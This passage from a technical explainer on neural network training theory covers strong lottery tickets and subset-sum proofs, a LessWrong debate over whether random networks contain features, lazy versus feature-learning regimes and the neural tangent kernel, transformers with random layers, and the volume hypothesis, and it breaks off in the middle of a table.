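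Their best-known result is on ImageNet. In a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that reached 73.3% accuracy. This matches a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights but falls short of the trained Wide ResNet-50, which reaches 78.1%. The match depended on an unusual way of setting the random weights, in which all weights in a layer have the same magnitude and only their signs are random. With the more common normal distribution, the subnetwork reached 67.95%.

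Later methods find much smaller subnetworks. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, attach a gate to each frozen weight. Each gate can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, and every open gate incurs a penalty. On CIFAR-10, they reached 88% accuracy with a Wide ResNet-50 after removing 90.5% of its weights, while edge-popup reached the same accuracy after removing 50%. The method worked less well on vision transformers. A Swin-T with half its weights removed reached 80%, compared with 87.26% for a trained one.

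### Why such subnetworks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that a wide enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork close to a good trained network. Let q be the tiny probability that a given random subnetwork is close enough. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network widens because S grows very quickly with width. The argument wrongly treats the subnetworks as independent, and it does not show how wide the network must be.

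Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They considered fully connected networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, as in the two-pixel example. For any target network with l layers and suitably bounded weights, a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons in each will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's on every input of bounded size.

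The proof rebuilds the target one weight at a time. A connection with weight w turns an input x into wx. For any number a,

a = max(0, a) − max(0, −a)

so two neurons placed in the middle of the connection can do the same job, one for positive values and one for negative values. This is why the random network needs twice as many layers. A middle neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v contributes an effective weight of u times v. Given enough random middle neurons, some pair will have effective weights close to the required ones. The mask keeps that pair and cuts the others.

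This construction requires a very large random network. In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) calculated how many random neurons are needed per target weight when the target network has ten layers of 100 neurons, the allowed error is 0.01 and the chance of failure is 1%. Malach and colleagues' bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁵. A better construction reduced this to 630.

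### Adding up random weights

The improvement comes from using several random weights together where Malach and colleagues looked for a single good match. Suppose the target weight is 0.5 and the random candidates are

0.31, −0.62, 0.84, −0.35 and 0.17.

The closest single candidate is 0.31, which is off by 0.19. But if several middle neurons feed the same output, their contributions add up. Keeping 0.84 and −0.35 and cutting the rest gives 0.49, off by only 0.01.

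Five candidates have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, counting the empty one, and each further candidate doubles the number. If the subset sums are spread fairly evenly, each doubling roughly halves the distance from the target to the nearest sum. Getting within 0.01 of the target then takes about log₂(100), or seven, candidates, and getting within one millionth takes about 20. Matching the target with a single candidate instead of a sum would take about a hundred candidates for the first error and about a million for the second.

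This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which involves finding a subset of given numbers that adds up to a target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) relies on a 1998 theorem by George Lueker. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, a quantity proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, with high probability, to approximate every target between −0.5 and 0.5 at once to within ε.

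To extend this from one weight to a whole network, they had to keep the small errors from adding up. A target with l layers of d neurons has roughly d²l weights, so each needs a much smaller error than the whole network may have. This costs little, because the required number of candidates grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The neurons in a layer can also share the same random middle neurons, with different connections cut for each. Pensia and colleagues prove that a random network with 2l layers is large enough if its width is at least

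C · d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant and δ the allowed probability of failure. The random network therefore has to be wider than the target only by a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single random network contains approximations to *every* target of that size whose weights satisfy the size limit.

Orseau and colleagues used a construction closer to binary notation. It builds any weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as 0.6875 is the sum of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. They drew the random weights from a distribution with many very small values so that pieces of every size would be available, and had the sizes shrink by a factor of 3/2 at each step instead of 2 to allow for the randomness.

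Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic factor is nearly necessary for networks with two layers. A network with N weights has at most 2^N subnetworks, one for each mask. For these to include an approximation within ε of every linear function from d inputs to d outputs (up to a fixed size), N must be at least proportional to d² log(1/ε). That is also roughly the number of bits needed to write down d² weights to precision ε. The bound holds for any distribution of starting weights, so no choice of initialisation can avoid it.

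### The extension to transformers

These proofs did not cover attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on others. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) supplied a proof for attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. An attention head multiplies one position's vector by a query matrix W_Q and another's by a key matrix W_K, then takes the inner product of the results to determine how much the first position draws on the second.

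Pruning a single random matrix cannot reproduce an arbitrary matrix, because pruning either keeps each entry's random value or sets it to zero. But the inner product between a query and a key depends only on W_Q multiplied by the transpose of W_K. Otsuka and colleagues therefore treat the two random matrices as two layers and use subset sums to approximate the combined matrix. The same method works for the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, so attention needs no extra layers.

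For H heads and input dimension d, the theorem requires key and value dimensions of order

d · log(H · d^(3/2) / ε)

This grows slightly faster than the input dimension, whereas heads in real models are usually much narrower than the input. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, each head has dimension 64 and the input has dimension 768. Otsuka and colleagues extend the proof to whole transformers, but only those without the normalisation layers that standard language models have.

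Their experiments suggest that the idea still has some use outside these conditions. They ran edge-popup on three GPT-2 models with random weights, using a dataset of Wikipedia articles. Enlarging the random query and key weights by a factor of about 2.8, as the proof suggests, lowered the subnetworks' error towards that of trained models.

### Searching for the mask

If a network contains good subnetworks before training, gradient descent may matter less than people think. Malach and colleagues concluded that pruning a random network is, in principle, as powerful as optimising its weights. Orseau and colleagues asked whether pruning could be the most important thing gradient descent does. They suggested that training might first drive unneeded weights to zero and then make only local adjustments.

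But edge-popup, the learned supermasks and Tsayag and Lindenbaum's gates all use gradient descent to find the mask, training scores, probabilities or gates instead of weights. In one experiment, Pensia and colleagues started with a network they had already trained to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST. A solver then replaced its 397,000 weights with sums containing about 3.7 million random numbers, which took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Accuracy stayed at 97.19%, but the solver needed the trained weights as targets.

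These subnetworks can be found without gradients. In *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) kept a population of 100 masks, combined pairs of them, occasionally flipped entries and retained the most accurate masks. Their largest network came close to 100% accuracy on a task with two crescent-shaped groups of points and averaged 91.6% on two overlapping rings. The method beat edge-popup on both tasks, but its accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. On images of handwritten digits eight pixels wide, it was almost always right with two digits but averaged just over 54% with all ten.

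So another search method can replace gradient descent in small cases, but some search is still needed. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find the best mask. Malach and colleagues point out that such a method would also solve the general problem of training small two-layer networks, which computer scientists believe is intractable in the worst case. Switching from weights to masks therefore does not make the problem easier. Orseau and colleagues write of networks with binary weights that "Pruning is as hard as learning." Ordinary training often works despite having the same worst-case difficulty.

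There is also no sharp boundary between masking and ordinary training. Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, gave each connection several fixed random values and trained the network to choose one, without removing any connections. With two values per connection, a small network reached 97.0% on MNIST, and with eight it reached 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network with eight values per connection outperformed the same network after ordinary training. If each connection had enough values to cover the whole range finely, choosing among them would amount to setting the weight freely, as ordinary training does.

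Zhou and colleagues note that a strong ticket can be stored as just a mask and one random seed. The seed doesn't depend on any images, while a mask that keeps 30% of Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights can hold about 60 million bits of information. Apart from what the architecture contributes, anything specific to photographs in Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetwork must therefore have come from the choice of mask.

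### Is a dog detector present before the cuts?

In 2021 several writers on the online forum LessWrong argued over what it means for a random network to "contain" something, in response to John Wentworth's post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021). Wentworth doubted that networks contain circuits for recognising dogs before training, because "Modern neural networks are big, but not that big."

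Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a random network probably contains detectors for edges and circles, and pointed out that researchers had found untrained subnetworks that were already decent at whole tasks. Another commenter, Vaniver, cited Zhou and colleagues' supermasks, along with older work in which random image filters did almost as well as learned ones.

In reply, Wentworth called the original wording careless and narrowed the claim. A random network is unlikely to have a neuron that reliably activates for dogs, because there are vastly more possible functions than neurons. Simple features such as edges, though, may well occur by chance. In a strong ticket, the neurons respond to dogs only after the mask has cut their other connections. Before that, their activity has little to do with dogs, so there is no reason to expect ordinary gradient descent to strengthen them.

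Cutting a connection can change the feature a neuron detects without changing the value of any weight. In the two-pixel network, a neuron with incoming weights of 0.3 from both pixels responds to the number of lit pixels. Cutting the connection from the right pixel makes the neuron respond to the left pixel alone.

Abram Demski objected that the theorems require only a logarithmic increase in size, because the number of possible circuits may be huge but so is the number of subnetworks. Demski allowed that a circuit present at the start might still be hard for gradient descent to find. Demski also asked why a single neuron should be the test, since gradient descent could also easily find a weighted combination of neurons that already responds to dogs. Wentworth agreed that the right standard probably lies between a single neuron and arbitrary pruning, and favoured one based on small changes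 to all the weights at once.

Wentworth offered Vaniver a thought experiment in which a network has many parallel connections between every pair of neurons, with strengths that are successive powers of two. By keeping some connections and cutting others, one can give any pair any total weight, and so build any circuit with that number of neurons. Yet Wentworth argued that it seems wrong to say the uncut network contains anything useful.

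This example is very close to the actual proofs. Orseau and colleagues' random weights act as a noisy version of those parallel connections, and the subset sums serve the same purpose less exactly. With the five candidates used earlier, keeping 0.84 and −0.35 gives 0.49, and keeping everything except 0.84 gives −0.49. So if the candidates "contain" the weight a dog detector needs, they also contain its opposite. By the same reasoning, a large enough random network contains a dog detector, a cat detector and a network that confuses the two.

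Vaniver accepted the example but thought Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple picture is. In a random network, each connection belongs to many subnetworks, and the gradient reflects how much the connection contributes to the good ones relative to the bad. Edge-popup's scores measure something similar, and they do lead to good subnetworks. So a connection can be useful for building a dog detector even if no neuron yet responds to dogs. This is a weaker claim than the one in dispute, which is that the random network already contains a dog detector.

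Another commenter, Viliam, compared the hypothesis to the sculptor's saying that the statue is already inside the stone. Viliam argued that the information distinguishing the statue from any other piece of stone comes entirely from the carving. Wentworth answered that the starting set of possibilities still matters. Most functions that fit the training data would fail on new data, so if training only discards candidates and real networks still perform well, the initial candidates must already be weighted towards functions that generalise.

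### What follows for ordinary training

Removing whole neurons is a purer test of selection than cutting individual connections, because it leaves the remaining neurons' incoming weights unchanged. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues proved that removing neurons is equivalent, up to a moderate difference in size, to freezing the hidden layer and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that such networks cannot efficiently approximate some single neurons of the standard kind, because either the number of random neurons or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting individual connections avoids this limit because it can change what the hidden neurons respond to. The power of strong tickets therefore comes from creating features that the uncut neurons did not have.

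The theorems also do not describe what ordinary training does to a network. They guarantee that a random network contains subnetworks matching targets that are narrower and half as deep, but not that it contains the full-sized network it will become after training. Ordinary training changes all the weights, and if it worked mainly by pruning, the surviving weights should stay fairly close to their starting values. The weights in Frankle and Carbin's tickets instead moved further than the rest.

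Strong tickets show that a network can perform well without finely tuned weights. It is enough to keep some random weights and cut the rest, provided there are enough to choose from. This does not make the particular random draw important, because the theorems hold for almost every draw and for every target within their limits. Two networks with different seeds can therefore yield much the same subnetwork under different masks, and a single network can yield very different subnetworks depending on the mask. The process that selects the mask determines which subnetwork results.

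## The view that gradient descent builds the features

Choosing a mask leaves every surviving weight at its random value. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights, but that doesn't guarantee new features. In the kind of training theorists understand best, the features stay as the random weights set them, and gradient descent only adjusts how much the network uses each one. The view that gradient descent builds the features depends on showing that successful networks do not train this way.

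### Training that leaves the features alone

Let θ₀ stand for all the initial weights, Δ for the change that training makes to them, and f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x. Increasing one weight p by a small amount Δₚ raises the output by about Δₚ times gₚ(x), the slope of the output with respect to that weight. When many weights change a little, the effects add up:

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ₁g₁(x) + Δ₂g₂(x) + … = f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x, θ₀)

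These are the slopes at initialisation, so they depend on the input and the initial weights but not on Δ. They act as fixed features, one per weight, and training sets only their coefficients. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network stays close to this approximation until training stops. In the opposite regime, called feature-learning or "rich", the hidden features change substantially.

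The two-pixel network illustrates these fixed features. At the random start, the first neuron has incoming weights of 0.6 and −0.2, the second has −0.1 and 0.5, and each has an outgoing weight of 0.5. With the biases held at zero, the six weights give six slopes, all of which are zero on the dark picture.

| Weight | Left lit | Right lit | Both lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, from left pixel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
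| Neuron 1, from right pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2, from left pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2, from right pixel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 1, outgoing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2, outgoing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are the neurons' activations. A network with frozen hidden neurons has only those two features, which are too few for the task, while all six are enough. The second row responds only to "both lit", which neither neuron does.

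Under the approximation, one solution is to raise the first neuron's left weight by 1.4 and the second's right weight by 1.5, and to lower the other two incoming weights by 1.85 each. In the real network, these changes switch the first neuron off on the fully lit picture, which makes it a detector for "left lit, right dark". The approximation doesn't capture this because it still uses the slopes from before training, when the neuron was active on that picture. The resulting error is small (the real output is 0.025 instead of 0), but the approximation represents a new feature as a new mixture of old ones.

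### The neural tangent kernel

The slopes also determine how training on one example affects the output on another. Suppose the output on x′ is too low by e. A gradient step of size η then changes each weight by η · e · gₚ(x′), which changes the output on x by η · e · K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + g₂(x)g₂(x′) + …

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. In the two-pixel network, K is 0.61 between the left-lit picture and itself, 0.49 between the left-lit and the fully lit picture, and 0 between the left-lit and the right-lit one. The output on the left-lit picture starts at 0.3 and should be 1. A step of size 0.1 on that picture alone raises its output by about 0.043. The step also raises the output on the fully lit picture by about 0.034, though that output should fall, and leaves the output on the right-lit picture unchanged.

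In general, K changes during training because the slopes do. Jacot and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, K approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and in that limit it stays constant throughout training. This function depends only on the network's depth, the operation each neuron applies, and the variance of the initial weights. If K is constant and the loss is squared error, the training error splits into independent components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate.

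In such a network, initialisation supplies every feature, yet the particular draw of initial weights hardly matters, because every draw from the same distribution gives the same kernel. The draw affects only the untrained network's output, which training then corrects on the training data. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture notes, raises the complaint that nothing happening inside the network during training affects how its output evolves.

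### What puts a network in the lazy regime

Large width can make a network train lazily, but Chizat and colleagues showed that the underlying cause is scale. They found that almost any model with trainable parameters can train lazily if its output starts near zero and small changes to its parameters have large effects on that output.

A model with two weights, a and w, is enough to see this. Its output is the product a · w minus the product's starting value, so the output begins at 0, and the target is 1. Both weights start at s, and training keeps them equal, so they end at √(s² + 1).

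| Starting weights s | Final weights | Change | Output after the step the approximation prescribes | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | about tenfold | 26 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.5% | 1.0025 | 0.005 |

From large starting weights, a tiny relative change reaches the target and the linear approximation is nearly exact. From small ones, the weights have to grow tenfold and the approximation is useless. The last column is Chizat and colleagues' criterion for squared error:

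κ = (distance from output to target) × (size of second derivatives) ÷ (size of first derivatives)²

Training is lazy when κ is far below 1, meaning that the error falls a long way before the slopes change much. Multiplying the output by a constant α divides κ by α, so starting at 1 with the output multiplied by 100 is as lazy as starting at 10. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes more recent work that finds a continuum between the regimes. Where training falls on it depends on the overall size of the initial weights and their relative sizes in different layers.

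The effect of width depends on how a network adds up its neurons' outputs. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) compares two conventions for this in a network with one hidden layer of n neurons.

If the output is the sum of the n hidden neurons' contributions divided by √n, the gradient for each hidden neuron also contains a factor of 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, one step moves each activation by roughly 0.01. The output still changes by a normal amount, because all these small movements push it in the same direction. With this scaling, the movement of the features shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the network becomes lazy.

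If the output is instead the sum divided by n, and the learning rate is n times as large, training changes each activation by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the network learns features at any width.

Yang and Hu then proved a general version for deeper fully connected networks, covering a family of rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width. If training is stable and the output changes at all, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. With the default scaling in common software, it follows a fixed kernel. They stress that this concerns the infinite limit and does not contradict the feature learning seen in ordinary finite-width networks. They also propose a rescaling, the maximal update parametrisation, that lets every layer learn features as much as stability allows.

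Some researchers object to the word "lazy". St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that the movement of each neuron vanishes with width while the combined movement of the layer does not, as Jacot and colleagues had also noted. This is compatible with Yang and Hu's result, which measures the change relative to the size of the layer. If a million neurons each move by 0.001, the layer's activations move a distance of 1, but the activations have a length of about 1,000. The movement is enough to change the output but too small to noticeably change which inputs produce similar activations.

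### Lottery tickets in the tangent space

John Wentworth's 2021 post doubted that random networks contain dog detectors and proposed a replacement for the lottery ticket picture. Wentworth had read that the weights of very large networks barely change during training, so a linear approximation around the initial weights works well in practice. If so, training searches only the functions that this approximation can produce, which Wentworth called the parameter tangent space. The lottery tickets would be functions in this space, and gradient descent would pick one that fits the data.

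This is a broader notion of what a random network contains than "some neuron already responds to dogs". It is also broader than Abram Demski's suggestion of a weighted combination of neurons, because the tangent space has a feature for every weight in every layer. In the two-pixel network, the tangent space has six features, while the neurons provide only two.

The tangent space account shares a weakness with strong tickets, because a tangent space with more dimensions than there are training examples will usually contain functions that fit any set of labels, right or wrong. When the linear approximation is exact and the loss is squared error, gradient descent in small steps reaches the solution closest to the initial weights, so it does not pick among the fitting functions more or less at random, as Wentworth thought it did.

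A more serious objection is that the proposal does not allow features to change, and much of deep learning depends on their changing. Developers routinely train a network on one large dataset, keep its hidden layers and train a new output layer for another task. Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit this first stage of training has no benefit, because the resulting hidden layers are no better than random ones. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors so that similar words lie close together. The vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random in the kernel limit, but feature learning separated the cities from the states, more clearly in wider networks.

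Wentworth later doubted that the linear picture applies to the latest language models, citing changes in architecture. Another commenter replied that the problem didn't require a new architecture, because the linear approximation already performs noticeably worse than ordinary training in plain fully connected networks.

### Frozen features against trained ones

A commenter on Wentworth's original post had proposed a direct test: find the best function in the tangent space, which for squared error only requires solving linear equations, and see whether it does as well as ordinary training. Chizat and colleagues had already run a very similar test. They multiplied the output of image networks by ten million, which made training almost perfectly linear, and compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those from ordinary training and from published methods that use fixed features.

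| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Fixed features designed by hand | – | 82.3% |
| Fixed random features | – | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The 28-point gap between the two versions of VGG-11 overstates the value of learned features. The linearised networks failed to fit even their training data, because they learn extremely slowly along some directions in the tangent space. Chizat and colleagues mention another linearised network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%. The best fixed random features came within 5.5 points of ordinary VGG-11 training, so learned features help on small photographs, but good fixed ones can achieve most of the same accuracy.

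Chizat and colleagues showed the harm of lazy training more clearly in a synthetic test. They generated data with a "teacher" network of three hidden neurons and trained a larger "student" network to imitate it. The student's neurons turned to point in the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small. They barely moved when the initial weights were large, though the student still fitted the training examples. With 100-dimensional inputs, the student's error on new examples grew with the size of the initial weights.

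*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) finds a similar difference on a continuous version of the two-pixel task. The training data omitted part of the input range, and only networks in the rich regime gave correct answers there. The lazy networks' hidden layers kept many dimensions of variation that came from the random weights, whereas the rich networks ignored irrelevant inputs.

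In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks learn to decide whether two inputs are the same. A neuron can help by giving the two inputs exactly opposite weights, so that matching inputs cancel. Rich networks develop pairs of opposite or equal weights. Lazy networks cannot, because their weights stay near their random initial values, and they need far more training examples to do the task.

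These are performance gaps in particular experiments, and a defender of fixed features could hope to close them with a larger network. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that for some functions this is hopeless, which is also what limits pruning by whole neurons. Their target is a single neuron, max(0, w* · x + b*), with d inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The learner gets r features, drawn at random without reference to the target, and may choose only their coefficients uᵢ. For suitable w* and b*, bringing the average squared error down to 1/50 requires

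r × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ exp(c · d)

for some constant c, so the left side must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features can themselves be deep random networks, so extra random layers don't help.

The difficulty arises because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so hardly any random neurons point near the target. Gradient descent does not have this problem because it can turn a neuron towards the target. Earlier work had proved that gradient methods easily learn single neurons of this kind.

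Yehudai and Shamir also proved that wide networks whose hidden weights stay near their random values can learn any polynomial of limited degree, though the required width grows exponentially with the degree. Fixed features are therefore enough for some functions, but their negative result shows that such features cannot explain everything gradient descent can learn, even when the function is as simple as one neuron.

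### How gradient steps make a feature

If gradient descent builds features, researchers should be able to watch one appear during training and explain where it came from. Theorists can now do this in small or simplified networks.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, work out exactly what a single step does. Their network has many layers but no cut at zero, so it can compute only linear functions of its input. They track how similar two training inputs look to each layer. Let K be the table of these similarities before the step, y the list of correct answers and n the number of examples. In a very wide network, the table for layer ℓ after one step of size η is

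K + (η² d_ℓ / n²) · K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

The added term depends on a score for each input, which is the sum of all the correct answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the one being scored. The step makes two inputs more alike if their scores have the same sign and less alike if the signs differ. In effect, the layer has acquired one new feature that points towards the answer. The multiplier d_ℓ is 1, 5 and 14 in the first three layers, so deeper layers change more.

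Bhandarkar and Hanin find that the new feature improves predictions when the inputs vary unusually strongly along one direction and the answer depends on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the changed features never beat the original ones with the best tuning. In 2022, Ba and colleagues found a similar single new direction after one step in a network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear operation, where it could improve predictions.

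*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) follows training for longer. The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they succeed on new ones, a delay researchers call grokking. Tian divides the training of a network with one hidden layer into three stages.

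1. The output layer fits the training answers using the random hidden features, which barely change. This stage is lazy.
2. The output layer now passes back a gradient that carries information about the answers. Each hidden neuron follows it independently, climbing a function E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖², where w holds the neuron's incoming weights, X the training inputs, Ỹ the answers with their average removed, and σ the operation the neuron applies. E is large when the neuron's activation goes up and down with the answers.
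3. Once some neurons have useful features, the gradient changes and pushes others towards the features still missing.

Tian proves that every peak of E is a wave of a single frequency when a network with a squaring operation is trained on modular addition using every pair of numbers. Random weights mix all frequencies, so a neuron that ends up with a single frequency acquired that form during training. The data determine where the peaks are, and the starting weights influence which peak a neuron climbs. The signal that drives the second stage vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide, which agrees with the kernel theory.

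In Tian's account, the lazy regime is a phase that a network can pass through. In experiments on remainders after division by 71, using networks with 2,048 hidden neurons, the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later. The networks went on to generalise only with weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights slightly. Weight decay kept the gradient to the hidden layer from vanishing after the networks had memorised the training data.

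*Alternating Gradient Flows* describes a different sequence for networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first all the neurons are dormant, contributing almost nothing to the output. Each one slowly turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, and while it is small its direction changes much faster than its size. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output noticeably. The error drops sharply, all the active neurons adjust, and the dormant ones start aligning with the error that is left. The training curve looks like a staircase, with the network learning one new feature at each drop.

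Here gradient descent builds the features in a fairly literal sense, though the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer or without nonlinear operations. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a feature in a large language model.

### What random layers can do

Untrained layers can perform surprisingly well, which is evidence against the view that gradient descent builds the features. Vaniver cited against Wentworth random image filters that did almost as well as learned ones. That result comes from 2009 work by Jarrett and colleagues, who trained only the output layer of a small convolutional network. Saxe and colleagues reported in 2011 that training the filters improved results less than changing the architecture did. These were small networks on small sets of images, where simple features such as edges may be enough.

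Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, give a stronger demonstration. A transformer language model has an embedding layer, which turns each word or symbol into a vector, then a stack of intermediate layers, then an output layer, which turns the final vector into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas froze the intermediate layers at their random values and trained only the two ends. They used four tasks:

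- modular addition, with remainders after division by 199;
- finding a marker earlier in a sequence and repeating the value that followed it;
- adding two ten-digit numbers digit by digit;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts, with two intermediate layers. Width is the length of the vectors.

| Task | Both ends trained, width 1,024 | Only output layer trained, width 1,024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 |
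|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a marker | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

Random intermediate layers were enough for all four tasks when the network was wide enough. In the marker task, the attention patterns resembled those in trained models, with one layer linking each value to its marker and the next finding the right value.

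Zhong and Andreas explain this by what they call subspace selection, in which training the embeddings steers the activity of the random layers into a few directions where those layers already compute something useful. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in activity after the first layer, compared with 21.5% in a fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%, so the activity was not concentrated in a small subnetwork of the kind the lottery ticket hypothesis describes.

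As the second column of the table shows, training the output layer alone did no better than guessing on modular addition. If the random layers had already contained the right features, that training should have been enough to read them off. The embeddings also had to be trained, and gradient descent arranged the numbers in circles, as in fully trained models. The random layers contributed a computation that works once the inputs are in the right form.

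The gaps were larger on harder tasks. When the task was to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, a fully trained model of width 128 got 80.5% right, while one with random intermediate layers got 4.5%. The random model had fewer weights to train, which explains part of the gap, but it also stored only 0.41 bits per trained weight, against 2.88 for the fully trained model. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. With about 10 million trained weights, it performed roughly as well as a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million, and adding more random layers did not help.

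Zhong and Andreas also had random transformers of width 512 imitate small target transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Random layers seem good at computations that fit into a few dimensions, as simple algorithms do, and poor at those that need many. They leave open whether a fully trained model develops its mechanisms from those already available in its random layers.

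### How far features move in larger networks

None of this settles how real language models train, since a wide enough model might still be close to the lazy limit. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that practical networks often operate far from that limit, and that learned features help most when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

The most direct evidence at scale comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained GPT-style models with 124 million to 4.5 billion weights on web text, using six optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes). Both the weights and the hidden activations changed substantially from their initial values, so lazy training does not describe these models.

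Within each setting, all six optimisers started from the same random weights and used the same data in the same order, but the resulting models had quite different weights and hidden activations. The shared start therefore did not fix the models' internals, which also depended on how each optimiser used the gradients. The models did share a pattern of errors. If one word was harder than another for one model to predict, it was harder for the other models by nearly the same margin. Changing the source of the training text could break this agreement.

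A network's features need not keep changing throughout training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the tangent kernel of a vision transformer over 800 passes through its data. The kernel changed quickly at first and was almost constant after 50 to 200 passes. The measurement covers only ten training images, but it fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that, after an early period, data order stops affecting where training ends up. A network may build its features early and then behave much like a linear model on top of them. The linear approximation would then hold around the partly trained weights rather than the initial ones.

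The training task also affects how far the weights move. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) compares a transformer trained from scratch to classify images with one that first learned to fill in missing parts of the same data. The encoder's input weights started at random with a length of 6.7, then moved 3.6 when trained from scratch and 18 during self-pretraining. The paper describes the movement from scratch as limited, but it varied greatly within the network. The weights that form attention queries in the first layer started with a length of 6.6 and moved 49 even when trained from scratch, much too far for lazy training.

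The lazy picture may still apply to language models during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable when developers fine-tune a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer. Fine-tuning would then select among existing features, much as Wentworth proposed, but earlier gradient descent would have produced those features.

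## The view that the architecture favours certain solutions under any search

Gradient descent can build a feature without explaining why the network learns that feature. If most weight settings that fit the training data also work on new data, almost any search that finds a fit would probably find one that works on new data. The random start and the details of gradient descent would then explain little about the result. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, because good solutions would fill a larger volume of weight space than bad ones.

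Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so some weight settings must fit the training data but be useless on other data. Many theorists think a bias in SGD steers training away from these settings. The volume hypothesis attributes most of this effect to the architecture instead.

### From weights to functions

The weight-to-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. Many settings produce the same function. If we draw the weights at random from the initialisation distribution, the probability P(f) of getting function f is the share of weight space that produces f.

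A full count is possible with a single neuron. The neuron takes the two pixels from the earlier example as input and outputs 1 if w_L · left + w_R · right is positive, and 0 otherwise. The two weights are drawn independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. Only their signs and relative sizes affect the output.

| Weights | Pictures with output 1 | Share of weight space |
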